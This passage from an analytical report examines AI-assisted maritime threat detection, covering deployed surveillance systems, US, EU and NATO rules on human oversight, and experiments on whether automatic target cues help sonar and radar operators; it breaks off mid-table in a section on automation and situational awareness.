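For the altered AIS and radar images, compressing the image worked better, with an error of 0.20. But compression can erase small, distant boats, so it may replace false alarms with misses. The cross-checks roughly tripled processing time, though it stayed under 0.3 seconds.

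Cross-checking relies on sensors failing independently, but interference can make them fail together. UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026) notes that ships' clocks and radar equipment also depend on GPS. Shipping Telegraph's *Mapping GNSS interference on shipping from the Black Sea to the Gulf* describes a survey in which 75 per cent of respondents listed AIS among the affected systems and 51 per cent listed radar.

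The defence could also hide real threats. Walter and colleagues believe that it rejected false camera contacts largely because neither AIS nor radar confirmed them. The system may be unable to distinguish these from a small wooden boat with no AIS transmitter and a weak radar echo. The researchers intended it to penalise only contacts that the other sensors ought to detect, but that requires knowing how well each sensor detects small boats in the current weather. If the system gets this wrong, it will give the operator a low confidence score for a real boat.

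## Which systems are in use, and what must their human supervisors do?

Navies and governments already use software that monitors ships and warns of possible threats, but they publish much more about its purpose than about its errors. The table compares two systems in use, one on order and one that was only an experiment.

| | Nordic Warden | SeaVision | Atlantic Net | Intelligent Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
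| Status | In use since January 2025 | In use since 2012 | Ordered in November 2026 | Finished research project |
| Owner | Joint Expeditionary Force, later NATO | US Department of Transportation | Royal Navy, with the company Ocean Infinity | UK Ministry of Defence |
| Data | AIS and other sources | AIS, coastal radar, satellite images, commercial risk scores | Underwater and surface sensors | A simulated naval scenario |
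| What the software does | Calculates each ship's risk and triggers warnings | Raises alerts under written rules | Will alert ships and aircraft to possible hostile activity | Recommends actions to a warship's crew |
| Who judges the output | Staff at a headquarters near London | Users in the US Navy and partner countries | Royal Navy and Royal Air Force crews | Military advisers acting as operators |
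| Public results | Apparently none | Lessons from exercises | None yet | Qualitative findings from trials |

### Systems in use

The Joint Expeditionary Force, a British-led military group of ten northern European countries, activated Nordic Warden around New Year 2025, days after a power cable between Finland and Estonia failed. Finland seized the tanker Eagle S, which it suspected of dragging its anchor for nearly 100 kilometres, as Ruitenberg (2025) reported in *British-led force to use AI in tracking Russia's shadow fleet*.

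According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Joint Expeditionary Force activates UK-led reaction system to track threats*, the software uses AIS and other data to calculate the risk posed by each vessel entering an area of interest. There were initially 22 of these areas, from the English Channel to the Baltic. The force also registered specific ships from Russia's "shadow fleet", which Russia uses to evade sanctions, to watch them more closely.

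Being on that list is weak evidence that a tanker will cause damage on any one voyage. Ruitenberg cites an estimate of 591 tankers in the shadow fleet, and presumably very few of their voyages damage anything. A list of Russian-linked tankers also would not necessarily include the Chinese-flagged ship suspected of damaging two Baltic data cables in November 2024. The risk score might have flagged that ship, but the ministry's announcement does not explain how the software calculates the score.

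It is also unclear whether a person checks each warning before it goes out. The ministry says the system sends a warning immediately, while Ruitenberg says the force sends it. Staff from all ten countries work together at the headquarters in Northwood and may well check warnings first, but other governments that receive a warning would want to know whether they do.

The force tested the system in June 2024 and again in an exercise that November. The Joint Expeditionary Force (2025) said the activation built on lessons from the first trial, but those lessons do not seem to be public. Lord Coaker (2026), a British defence minister, said in the written answer *Seas and Oceans* that the force later handed Nordic Warden to NATO as part of Baltic Sentry, NATO's operation to protect cables and pipelines in the Baltic.

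The Fitburg case of December 2025 would be a good test of Nordic Warden, because Finland's coastguard began its search only after a cable had failed. The system may not have been monitoring that stretch of water, or it may have raised no alert, or raised one that nobody acted on in time. Neither the British government nor NATO seems to have published an explanation.

SeaVision, a simpler and older system, is a website where approved users can see ships' positions and past movements on a map. Users choose which events trigger an alert, such as two ships meeting at sea. A US government transport research centre built it for American naval forces in Africa. Countries that want access must contribute data.

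Most public lessons about SeaVision come from exercises. During Obangame Express, a 2024 exercise off West Africa, SeaVision's usefulness depended on how much information partner countries' ships supplied. Dark vessels remained a problem because satellite images were not always available or clear. Users also differed in how well they could analyse what they saw. These lessons cover data and training but don't include a hit rate or a false alarm rate.

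### Systems on order and on trial

The Royal Navy is buying Atlantic Net, a network of sensors and uncrewed craft in the North Atlantic, to detect Russian submarines and protect seabed cables. It is meant to give warships and submarines earlier warning of threats, according to a Royal Navy press release in Naval News' *UK Launches £90M 'Atlantic Net' Project to Protect Undersea Cables* (2026). But the first usable version is not due until September 2027, according to Forces News' *Atlantic Net*, and the network should cover three times the initial area by February 2028.

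Ocean Infinity will provide the system as a service under the navy's direction. Steve Prest, a retired commodore, told Forces News that few navies contract out the search for submarines and that this company could be the first to do it. The arrangement could make responsibility harder to trace. If the company's software or staff discard a faint sound before it reaches the navy, the navy's operator cannot correct the mistake. It is unclear from the public descriptions who will do this filtering.

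The British Defence Science and Technology Laboratory has been more open about Intelligent Ship, a project that tested how a warship's crew might work with several AI programs at once. Tate and Cooke describe its three phases in *Human Autonomy Teaming in Naval C2* (command and control). In the second phase, the laboratory's military advisers acted as operators in a simulated naval scenario, working with programs for tasks such as navigation, power supply and choosing weapons. The researchers assessed the advisers' trust and situational awareness, and how easy the system was to use.

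The trial revealed problems in managing the programs and the information they produced. Two programs could also recommend conflicting actions. The project therefore explored software to settle such conflicts, and proposed another program to divide tasks between people and machines and help operators stay aware of what the machines were doing. These additions might reduce the operator's workload, but they would give the operator more software to understand.

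These findings help designers, but they are qualitative and come from two employees of the laboratory that ran the project. They do not show whether AI helped the advisers find more threats or understand the situation better.

### Wider coverage, faster processing and earlier warning

John Healey, as British defence secretary, argued that Nordic Warden made it possible to monitor large areas of sea with comparatively few resources. This is probably the strongest argument for such systems, because a small staff could not continuously compare every ship in 22 areas with normal traffic, and a person watching one fishing fleet closely cannot also watch the next cable.

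Dimitrov (2024) argues in *Applying Artificial Intelligence for improving Situational awareness and Threat monitoring at sea* that radar, sonar, satellites and intelligence reports can produce more data than a naval staff can analyse in time, and that tired or overloaded people make mistakes. Software can combine these sources as the data arrives and may detect small changes that people overlook, which gives commanders more time to respond. Dimitrov expects models to raise fewer false alarms as they learn from past data.

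The first part of this argument is persuasive, since a dragging anchor can break a cable if no one notices it quickly. The expectation about false alarms is less certain because there are few confirmed threats to learn from, and traffic can change faster than a model does. Dimitrov argues mainly from what the technology can do rather than from measurements of operators using it, but he recommends pilot projects, tests in realistic conditions and gradual introduction, which could supply those measurements.

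The Center for International Maritime Security essay *Accelerate Human-Machine Teaming in the Maritime Operations Center* favours using AI to detect threats in US Navy operations centres, but only if operators trust its output. The essay proposes building that trust through transparency, reliability and thorough training.

An early warning also has little value if there is no ship to send. The British parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy (2026) told the armed forces minister that physically stopping ships matters more than monitoring key sites. It worried that ordinary trawlers and tankers could damage cables during a crisis, when the fleet would have many other tasks. Better detection would not solve that problem, though it might help commanders decide where to send the few ships they have.

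### What the public evidence leaves out

Evidence on operators is also lacking outside the maritime field. *State-of-the-Art in Human-Centric Studies of AI-Enhanced Situational Awareness* (Salmela, Okkonen and Heikkiniemi, 2025) reviewed research on AI for soldiers, police officers, border guards and others in security work. It found that developers and researchers often judge these systems by technical measures such as accuracy, precision and hit rate.

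Their search found 724 journal articles, of which 135 remained after a first check for relevance. They then rejected 95 of these (70 per cent) because the studies measured the AI's performance without assessing how people worked with it or whether it improved their awareness. The final set contained 39 articles.

The review covers much more than ships, and it would not have included tests that navies keep secret. Salmela and colleagues mostly counted how often words appeared in the 39 articles, so their review does not show whether AI improved awareness on average. But the pattern they found is a serious problem for anyone deciding whether to buy a system. In the earlier example of an overloaded surveillance centre, a technical test would have given the detector's hit rate as 95 per cent, but the detector and its operator together achieved only about 45 per cent.

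A useful evaluation of Nordic Warden would measure how many alerts operators receive during a watch, how long they take to check each one, and how often they accept a false alert or dismiss a real one. It would also compare their performance with and without the software. No such figures seem to be public for either of the two systems in use.

Governments have a reason for secrecy. In June 2026 a member of parliament asked how many sanctioned shadow fleet ships had passed through British waters. Carns (2026), then the armed forces minister, replied in the written answer *Russia* that the ministry would not disclose the number or its decision-making process, because this could help adversaries. Smugglers could likewise use detailed hit rates to work out which ships get through. It would be less risky to publish how operators performed in a simulation with invented ships, as researchers do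 in other fields.

### US rules when monitoring feeds weapon use

A mistaken alert in a surveillance centre may waste a patrol, but on a warship it may lead to a missile launch. The main US policy on the warship case is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, so it almost certainly does not cover SeaVision.

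The directive divides weapons according to who selects the target:

- A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may still find, track and identify possible targets, cue them to the operator and rank the selected ones.
- An *autonomous* weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.
- An *operator-supervised autonomous* weapon can do the same, but a person can intervene and stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage.

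Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces use them. Supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship against sudden or massive attacks by incoming objects, such as missiles, are exempt from this review. These attacks also leave the supervisor the least time to step in.

Many of the duties fall on designers and commanders. Displays must be easy for trained operators to understand, for example by distinguishing the operator's actions from the system's. They must also show the system's status clearly, and operators need clear procedures for turning functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators are trained to exercise judgement over the use of force. They must also review that training regularly, including what it teaches about the system's limits when an enemy interferes with it. Operators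 must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

The duty to show the system's status addresses a real danger, since Gettysburg's operators saw "unknown" when the ship's own identification equipment was faulty. Under the directive's definition, system failure can also result from faulty interaction between people and machines, so an investigator who follows it should examine the display and the procedures as well as the operator.

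The central requirement is much vaguer. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not explain that phrase, as the Arms Control Association has pointed out. The directive also sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum number of contacts for one person to supervise. An operator who approves a target one second after a cue appears has arguably kept control over the selection.

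Another gap in the directive is software that is not part of a weapon. A classifier in a separate surveillance system might label a contact hostile on a shared display, which might lead a crew to fire. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. The directive would then cover more of the steps between detecting a contact and firing on it.

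Parts of the directive's 2023 wording may no longer apply. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes an argument over what the new version should cover.

### European and NATO rules

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to give supervisors the necessary training, authority and support.

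These duties would suit a naval operations room, but the Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion may not cover a coastguard that uses ship-tracking software for policing or fisheries control. Article 14 may still not apply to that coastguard, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not name ship monitoring. The article's duties have not yet taken effect, because an amendment in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

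NATO, which took over Nordic Warden, adopted its own principles for military AI in 2021. These include clear human responsibility, AI that people can understand and trace, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The US directive contains similar principles and makes personnel responsible for developing and deploying AI as well as for using it. That wording could spread responsibility beyond the person at the display. However, neither set of principles specifies how many alerts one person can reasonably handle.

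### What a destroyer officer would ask for

Retired naval officer John Babick turns such principles into practical demands in his July 2026 essay, *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027*. An XO, or executive officer, is a ship's second-in-command. Babick describes crews who work six hours on and six hours off for weeks, on ships that may lose their satellite connection because of a fault, enemy jamming or the need to stay silent.

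Babick first demands that AI run entirely on the ship's own computers and work as well without a connection as with one. It should also show the data behind its conclusions and how uncertain it is. When it fails, watchkeepers should notice before the failure becomes dangerous. He warns that a model trained in peacetime may give confident but wrong advice in combat.

Babick is equally concerned that crews will lose skills. He argues that satellite navigation eroded the US Navy's skill in navigating by the stars within a generation. Before a ship adopts an AI tool, the executive officer should therefore ask whether a manual procedure exists, whether watchkeepers have trained to work without the tool, and whether the crew still has the knowledge that the tool provides. Babick wants AI to improve performance without leaving the crew less capable when it is unavailable.

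Babick works for EdgeRunner, a defence technology company, and has experience with AI that runs locally, so he may have a commercial interest in his first demand. His essay is based on experience and argument rather than test results, and is more about maintenance, paperwork and training than threats. Still, a crew that loses its AI in combat would plainly need to be able to work without it.

A surveillance centre may be unable to meet the same standard. If it adopts AI to watch more sea than its staff could unaided, it cannot return to manual work without losing coverage. The best it can do is decide in advance which cables and straits to watch first when the software fails, and practise doing so. Babick also wants watchkeepers to question the system's advice by asking what data it used and left out. That takes time, which reduces the labour the system saves.

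### Blame without time or information

Babick holds that a commanding officer who accepts a machine's recommendation is entirely responsible for the outcome. Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the June 2026 presidential memorandum similarly places accountability for military AI within the chain of command instead of with outside regulators. A clear rule like this stops officers from blaming the software for decisions they could have questioned, but it is harder to defend when they had no real chance to do so.

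Suppose an operator receives 60 alerts in an hour and needs five minutes to check each one. The operator can check only 12 and dismisses the other 48 unchecked, including one about a ship dragging its anchor towards a cable. In the log, this looks like the operator's failure, because the software raised a correct alert and the operator rejected it. But it was predictable from the number of alerts and the time each check takes that four in five would go unchecked.

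A lower alert threshold can improve the software's measured hit rate while making the operator more likely to overlook a real threat. If the operator does overlook one, the people who set the threshold and the number of staff contributed to that miss. If investigators count only the operator's last decision as a cause, the organisation has little reason to hire more staff or buy a better detector.

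Extra time doesn't help much if the operator lacks information. Someone who sees only a high risk score cannot tell whether it comes from a sudden drop in speed, a place on a watchlist or a false AIS position. The operator may then accept the score because they have no basis for rejecting it. Investigators of the Gettysburg shooting blamed the captain's judgement most, even though equipment was faulty.

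Tate and Cooke compare the problem with driver assistance in cars. Operators always need to be certain what they are responsible for, and they need enough situational awareness to take over. This is especially difficult if the amount of automation changes with the threat or workload, so Tate and Cooke call for a clear policy on when it may change and how operators will know. They also suggest operators may need to take manual control in peacetime to keep their awareness and experience, and to learn the system's limits.

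To investigate a missed threat fairly, investigators would therefore need to know who set the threshold, how many alerts were waiting, what the display showed and how long the operator had to act. Navies could record all of this automatically and give it to investigators without making it public.

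## Do automatic target cues help operators find more threats?

A cue can help an operator notice an object they would have overlooked, or decide that a doubtful object is a threat. In the most relevant public experiment, trained military personnel gained neither benefit, finding about 79 per cent of targets both with and without cues. Other experiments found large gains, mostly where the software did a part of the task that people do badly.

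### A day and a night of sonar images

In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) tested 36 active-duty personnel formally trained to search sonar images of the seabed for threats. They had recruited 41 but excluded five who might have slept during the experiment. The images came from real practice missions. The researchers inserted artificial targets that matched real types, which they do not disclose.

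Before each session, operators learned which of three target types was the primary one. Each set of images contained five primary targets and five targets of the other types, among rocks, sand ripples, fish traps and sunken ships. Operators scrolled through the seabed images, drew a box around each suspected target, named its type and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In sessions with cues, a dashed circle marked each object the software classified as a primary target, and the operator clicked "accept" or "reject". The circle came with no explanation and no indication of how likely it was to be correct.

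The sessions began at about 7:00, 18:00, 0:30 and 7:00 the next morning, and the operators had no sleep, caffeine or nicotine in between. Each operator worked without cues in one of the first two sessions and with cues in the other three. The table combines the first two sessions as "rested".

| | Rested, no cues | Rested, cues | 0:30, cues | 7:00 next day, cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (primary targets) | 78.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
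| False alarm measure | 80.2% | 82.1% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Sensitivity (A′) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Wrong cues accepted (misuse) | – | 27% | 21% | 23% |
| Right cues rejected (disuse) | – | 22% | 17% | 19% |
| How well confidence tracked accuracy | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Trust in the cues (1 to 7) | – | 3.40 | 3.20 | 2.91 |
| Time taken | 89 min | 103 min | 84 min | 73 min |

Like d′, A′ measures how well an operator tells targets from other objects, but it doesn't assume that scores follow bell curves. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The measure of confidence is the chance that an operator was more confident in a randomly chosen correct detection than in a randomly chosen wrong one.

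Rested operators found about as many targets with cues as without. There were 36 operators and five primary targets per session, so the hit rates work out to about 143 of 180 targets with cues and 142 without. The researchers calculated that this result was about 5.5 times as probable if cues made no difference as under their alternative hypothesis. But each target counted for 20 percentage points of an operator's score, and scores varied widely, so the data are also compatible with a true gain or loss of roughly ten points.

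The order of the sessions mattered more than the cues. Half the operators began without cues and found 72 per cent of primary targets, then found 78 per cent with cues in the evening. The others began with cues and found 81 per cent, then 86 per cent without them. Both groups improved by about five points, which looks like an effect of practice.

Operators took 14 minutes longer on average with cues, perhaps because they had to judge each circle as well as search. The statistical evidence for this difference was weak, but the results don't suggest that cues saved time.

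### An unusual false alarm measure

Smith and colleagues' false alarm rate of about 80 per cent leaves out harmless objects that operators simply passed over, so it does not mean that operators called 80 per cent of harmless objects targets. In most experiments, every harmless object correctly ignored lowers the rate. Smith and colleagues counted a correct rejection only when an operator correctly named a non-primary target or rejected a wrong cue. An operator who correctly names four non-primary targets and marks sixteen rocks and fish traps as targets therefore scores 16 ÷ (16 + 4), or 80 per cent, even after correctly passing over a thousand other rocks.

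Cues also add decisions to the calculation of the false alarm rate. Suppose the same operator now sees ten wrong cues, accepts three and rejects seven. The rate falls to 19 ÷ (19 + 11), or 63 per cent, although the operator has made three more mistakes. In the experiment, the rate did not fall when rested operators had cues, perhaps because there were few wrong cues or because the operators marked more harmless objects on their own. A′ depends on the same rate, so comparing 0.58 with 0.55 is less informative than comparing hit rates.

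The scoring was also strict. Operators scored a miss if they found a primary target but named the wrong type, or if they marked it correctly but rejected its cue. The second rule applied only in sessions with cues and could have hidden a small benefit from them.

The researchers also did not measure situational awareness. They could have asked operators which stretches of seabed had the most clutter, or where a target would be hardest to see. An operator who knows this can tell a commander which areas need a second search, even if they missed as many targets as an operator who doesn't know it.

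### Did the cues protect tired operators?

The operators found as many targets when tired as when rested. By the last session, they rated their sleepiness at 8 on a nine-point scale, up from 4 on the first morning. Their average alertness, estimated from wristband data, was 58 out of 100, and scores below 70 indicate a high risk of mistakes.

Nobody searched without the cues at night, so it is unclear whether they kept performance up. In an earlier experiment by Smith and colleagues with the same simulation, performance held up through a similar night without any cues, and they think training and practice are the more likely explanation. Everyone did the sessions in the same order, so practice increased along with fatigue, and the two may have cancelled out. A direct test would have half the operators do the last session without cues. The researchers could not arrange more overnight sessions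 because the operators were available only during a limited training period.

Fatigue did seem to affect how well operators knew when they were right. Their average confidence in wrong detections rose from 2.11 when rested to 2.46 on the last morning, while their confidence in hits stayed at about 3.6. Navies use such ratings to decide what to send to inspect or destroy an object. A tired operator who is more confident that a rock is a threat may send a vehicle to it and delay the inspection of a real threat. There was no night session without cues, so it is unclear whether they contributed.

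Operators' trust in the cues fell from 3.40 to 2.91 on a seven-point scale, but they accepted and rejected cues at about the same rates as before. This fits Lee and See's distinction between trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Smith and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to fatigue, partly because the operators' ratings of their familiarity with the system did not change. However, someone can see many more of a tool's mistakes without feeling more familiar with it, so the unchanged ratings don't rule out mistakes as a cause.

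An experiment at Dalhousie University in Canada, published in 2023, makes repeated use a more plausible explanation for falling trust. Fifty psychology students looked for mines in 340 sonar images with advice from an automated system and from a supposed human colleague, whose answers the researchers had scripted. The system's errors were mostly false alarms for one group and mostly missed mines for the other, but it was wrong on about 31 per cent of images in both. Trust in the system fell in both groups within a session of at most two hours, even though the students had not lost a night's sleep.

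The type of mistake affected the students' trust in others more than their trust in the system. Students whose system raised fewer false alarms trusted the human colleague more, and only they grew more confident in themselves. They may have found mines that the system missed and taken this as a sign of their own skill. All the students gave their own answer before seeing any advice, which makes it possible to see what the advice changed. But the researchers left the detection results for a separate publication, so this part of the work does not show whether either adviser helped students find more mines.

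### How a good detector can add nothing

Smith and colleagues could not disclose how accurate the cues were, for security reasons. They say only that the software marked a high proportion of the primary targets and resembled systems in use. Even an excellent detector could have produced their result, as a short calculation shows:

combined hit rate = c × a + (1 − c) × u

Suppose the software cues 90 per cent of targets. Rested operators accepted about 78 per cent of correct cues. They found 79 per cent of targets when working without cues, and we assume they would find the same share of the targets that the software doesn't cue. Overall, they would find 0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 0.79, or about 78 per cent, of targets.

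A better detector would not have helped. In the next table, the hit rate for uncued targets stays at 79 per cent while the other two numbers vary.

| Correct cues accepted | Software cues 50% of targets | Software cues 90% | Software cues 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 78.5% | 78.1% | 78.0% |
| 90% | 84.5% | 88.9% | 89.9% |
| 98% | 88.5% | 96.1% | 97.8% |

In the top row, improving the software from 50 to 99 per cent does not raise the total share of targets found. Cues raise the total only if operators accept correct cues more often than they would have found the same targets alone. If cues also make operators search the rest of the seabed less carefully, the total falls. If operators found only 50 per cent of uncued targets, the total would be about 75 per cent, which is worse than with no cues.

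The rejected cues suggest that when operators missed a target, they had usually looked at it but not recognised it. Without cues, they missed 21 per cent of primary targets. With a circle drawn around a primary target, they still rejected it 22 per cent of the time. If most misses had happened because operators never looked at the right spot, the circles should have prevented many of them. Operators also had up to three hours to scroll through the images and could zoom in, so failure to recognise targets seems the likely explanation, although the strict scoring and small number of targets leave some doubt.

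A plain circle does little to help operators recognize a target because it adds no detail to the image. It would be good evidence of a target if operators knew that nine in ten circles were correct, but these operators had to judge the system's accuracy from experience, without ever learning which of their answers were right. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues tested what happens when people searching for mines learn that the system's false alarm rate has changed (*The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, 2021).

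Accepting every cue would not solve the problem either, because operators would accept all the software's false alarms and their judgement would add nothing for the objects the software marks. Operators need to accept more of the correct cues without accepting many more of the wrong ones.

### Cues that raise confidence but not accuracy

An older experiment with radar images of land targets also found no average benefit from cues, but the average combined gains and losses. *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) describes how twelve volunteers at a US Air Force base searched for a mobile missile launcher. None had operational experience with radar. They viewed 180 images with cues and the same 180 without. Every image contained the launcher and two other vehicles, and each cued image had four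 boxes marking possible targets.

The boxes made the volunteers more confident but no more accurate, no faster and no better at telling the launcher from other objects. In a third of the cued images, all four boxes marked the wrong thing, and the volunteers did worse than they did without boxes. They did best when most of the boxes marked vehicles. A cue that helps in two-thirds of images can therefore add nothing overall if it misleads people badly enough in the rest.

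Higher confidence without higher accuracy is a problem because a commander may act on it. Smith and colleagues did not find this effect in rested operators. Their confidence in hits was 3.65 with cues and 3.62 without, and their confidence in false alarms was slightly lower with cues. The results of the two experiments may differ because of training or because of having to accept or reject every cue, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to tell which.

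Cues can also change how willing people are to report a target. Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007) tested twelve expert analysts of radar images with cues of varying reliability. More reliable cues led to more hits but also more false alarms, while less reliable cues led to fewer of both. According to a signal detection analysis, the analysts had changed their threshold for reporting a target but had not become better at telling targets from other objects.

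### Where people found more threats

Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, found a clear gain in a simulation where one of six ships was hostile. They analysed results from 126 people recruited online in the United States. Participants moved their own ship one step at a time and watched how the others responded. The hostile ship either hunted the participant's ship by moving closer or shadowed it by copying its movements. The other five followed their own plans. About a quarter of every ship's moves were random, so a single move was weak evidence of hostility.

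After five moves, the software began to highlight the ship whose past moves best fitted one of the hostile patterns. Participants could stop when they felt sure, then had to name both the ship and its behaviour. With the software, their accuracy rose by about 25 percentage points to 75 per cent, and they needed about 16 moves instead of 20. In the last two trials, without the software, accuracy fell below its original level, so practice does not explain the gain.

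The software was much better at this task than the participants. Without help, people had to remember how six ships responded to a long series of moves, which overloaded their memory, while the software could keep count for them. A dashed circle on a sonar image, by contrast, only marks a location and leaves the hardest part, deciding what the object is, to the operator.

Even so, the participants did worse than the software alone, which was right 87 per cent of the time. They followed its advice in 87 per cent of trials overall and in 71 per cent of the trials where it was wrong. Those figures imply that they followed about 89 per cent of its correct advice:

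0.87 × 0.89 = 0.77

They therefore reached the right ship by following correct advice in about 77 per cent of trials. They named the wrong behaviour in some of these trials but gained a little by overruling wrong advice, which brings the total close to the measured 75 per cent. The same calculation explains why Patton and colleagues found a gain and Smith and colleagues did not. Patton's participants accepted 89 per cent of correct advice in a task where they succeeded about half the time alone, while Smith's operators accepted 78 per cent in a task where they succeeded 79 per cent of the time alone.

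See and colleagues review several experiments that fit this explanation, in which people identified seven types of ship from infrared images. In one, software that suggested the type improved accuracy even when it was right only half the time, because that is still well above the one in seven expected from guessing. In another, people had between two and eight seconds to decide, and the software helped reliably when it was right 70 or 90 per cent of the time. In a third, the software helped most when it was accurate and the image was badly distorted, which made the ship hard to identify by eye.

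The number of false cues also matters. In a 1986 experiment that See and colleagues describe, people found 67 per cent of targets in radar images without cues. With cues, they found 93 per cent when the software gave no false cues, 90 per cent when it gave one per image, and 67 per cent when it gave three. Participants in another experiment found more than four false cues per image distracting, but felt uneasy when there were too few.

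We can't assume that any of these gains would carry over to a naval watch. Patton's participants had no known naval training and knew that every trial contained exactly one hostile ship. An operator on watch usually faces none, so following the highlighted ship every time would produce repeated false alarms. Making cues more persuasive also carries a risk. Warden (2023) found that the most effective augmented-reality cue, one overlaid on the user's view, was also the one that people more often followed without examining the images.

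### Dividing the images between person and algorithm

In the experiments above, the operator checked the software's suggestions and often searched the whole image too. An alternative is to give some images to the software and others to the operator. Sonar recognition works better on smooth sand than among rocks and ripples, so it makes sense to divide the images by seabed type.

In a hypothetical example of the possible gain from target cues, a survey area contains 100 mines, 60 on smooth seabed and 40 on complex seabed.

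| Who searches | Found on smooth seabed | Found on complex seabed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator searches everything | 48 | 28 | 76 |
| Algorithm searches everything | 54 | 20 | 74 |
| Algorithm takes smooth, operator takes complex | 54 | 28 | 82 |

Dividing the images between the operator and the algorithm finds more mines than either could find alone, and the operator has less seabed to search. The operator also cannot reject the algorithm's correct detections on smooth seabed; in the earlier calculation, such rejections cancelled the benefit of cues. But nobody looks for the six mines that the algorithm misses on smooth seabed or filters out its false alarms. If someone reviews all of its detections, that person could again reject correct ones.

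Lopera Tellez (2019), in *Human-in-the-loop for autonomous underwater threat recognition*, tested such a division with sonar images from real mine-hunting exercises off Belgium. Software mapped the difficulty of each part of the seabed by how patchy its texture looked, and the map determined which images went to expert operators and which to algorithms. These trials, and later tests by Lopera Tellez that also sorted images by pixel size, supported keeping the operator in the process and using algorithms to extend what the operator could do. This evidence is more realistic than a student experiment, but it comes from one stretch of seabed, and the same division may not work on rockier ground.

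The division also depends on an accurate map of the seabed. *Terrain characterisation for online adaptability of automated sonar processing* (2024) describes software that groups similar patches of seabed, after which an operator labels typical examples from each group. If several labels apply to one area, the software can use either the most common or the most difficult. For dividing a mine search, using the most difficult label would be safer because it sends doubtful areas to the operator, but it would save less work.

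In another arrangement, the algorithm screens all the images first and passes on only those likely to contain a target. UC San Diego's *Computer scientists combine computer vision and brain computer interface for faster mine detection* describes a test with 450 sonar images containing 150 dummy mines. Six people viewed the full set and then a set that an algorithm had screened, while sensors on their heads recorded brain activity that showed when an image caught their attention. Screening made the search faster. It also raises the share of images that contain a mine, which could make operators less likely to miss rare targets. But operators can't find a mine in an image that the algorithm has discarded. Mines were also far more common in this test than in a real survey.

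In *On human perception and automatic target recognition*, Williams, Couillard and Dugelay (2014) used data from a real mine search at sea to compare several ways of dividing work between people and software. They measured recognition performance against the human effort each one required. This is a fairer test of the software than hit rate alone, because an algorithm that finds no extra mines may still be worth having if it halves the operator's work. By that standard, the cues that Smith and colleagues tested did poorly with rested operators, who found no more targets and spent no less time searching.

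## Does automating more of the task reduce the operator's situational awareness?

Many researchers expect that as software takes over more of a task, the work goes better and takes less effort, but the operator understands less of the situation and copes worse when the software fails. The evidence supports the benefits well, but the drawbacks less consistently. In simulated submarine tasks, automation often reduced awareness, but people could usually take over again when they knew it had stopped. Smith and colleagues tested sonar cues but didn't measure operators' awareness, so their results don't show whether the cues reduced it.

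### Why more automation might mean less awareness

Researchers call this trade-off the *lumberjack effect*, because taller trees fall harder. The height of the tree stands for the degree of automation.

An operator who judges a ship by watching its track notices when it slows from 11 knots to 6. If software classifies the ship, the operator can read the label without ever looking at the speed. If software also calls the ship by radio, the operator may see only a line in a log. With each step of automation, the operator has less reason to look at the information they would need if the software failed.

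Lower workload can also reduce situational awareness. Operators with spare time often spend it on another task, and freeing them to do so is usually why the organisation bought the software. Others become less engaged because they have too little to do. A long run of correct results also gives operators good reason to check less often, and over months they may lose the skill to do the work themselves.

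Poor situational awareness and poor *return to manual* (taking over a task when the automation fails) do not always occur together. An operator who has lost track of the contacts may recover within seconds by looking at a clear display. Lack of practice may also leave an operator unable to calculate which contact will pass closest, even if they know exactly where every contact is.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the software fails and how much a mistake costs when it does. Let G be the gain in accuracy while the software works, L the loss when it fails, f the share of cases in which it fails, and w the cost of a mistake during a failure relative to an ordinary mistake. Automation helps on balance when:

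(1 − f) × G > f × L × w

Suppose an operator classifies 80 per cent of contacts correctly without help, 95 per cent with working software and 60 per cent when the software fails. The gain from working software, G, is then 0.15, and the loss when it fails, L, is 0.20. If all mistakes are equally harmful, automation is worthwhile if it fails in fewer than 43 per cent of cases. But failures at sea may come when an enemy is jamming signals, which is when mistakes are most dangerous. If a mistake during a failure is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary one, automation is worthwhile only if it fails in fewer than about 0.7 per cent of cases.

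### What eighteen experiments found

The main evidence for the trade-off is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Some of the researchers behind it, including Wickens and Onnasch, later defended it against critics in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The experiments came from several fields, including aviation and process control, and each compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked the degrees within each experiment and calculated how closely each outcome followed the ranking. A correlation of 1 means the outcome rose with every step up in automation, and −1 means it fell with every step.

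| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation | Probability of a result this strong by chance |
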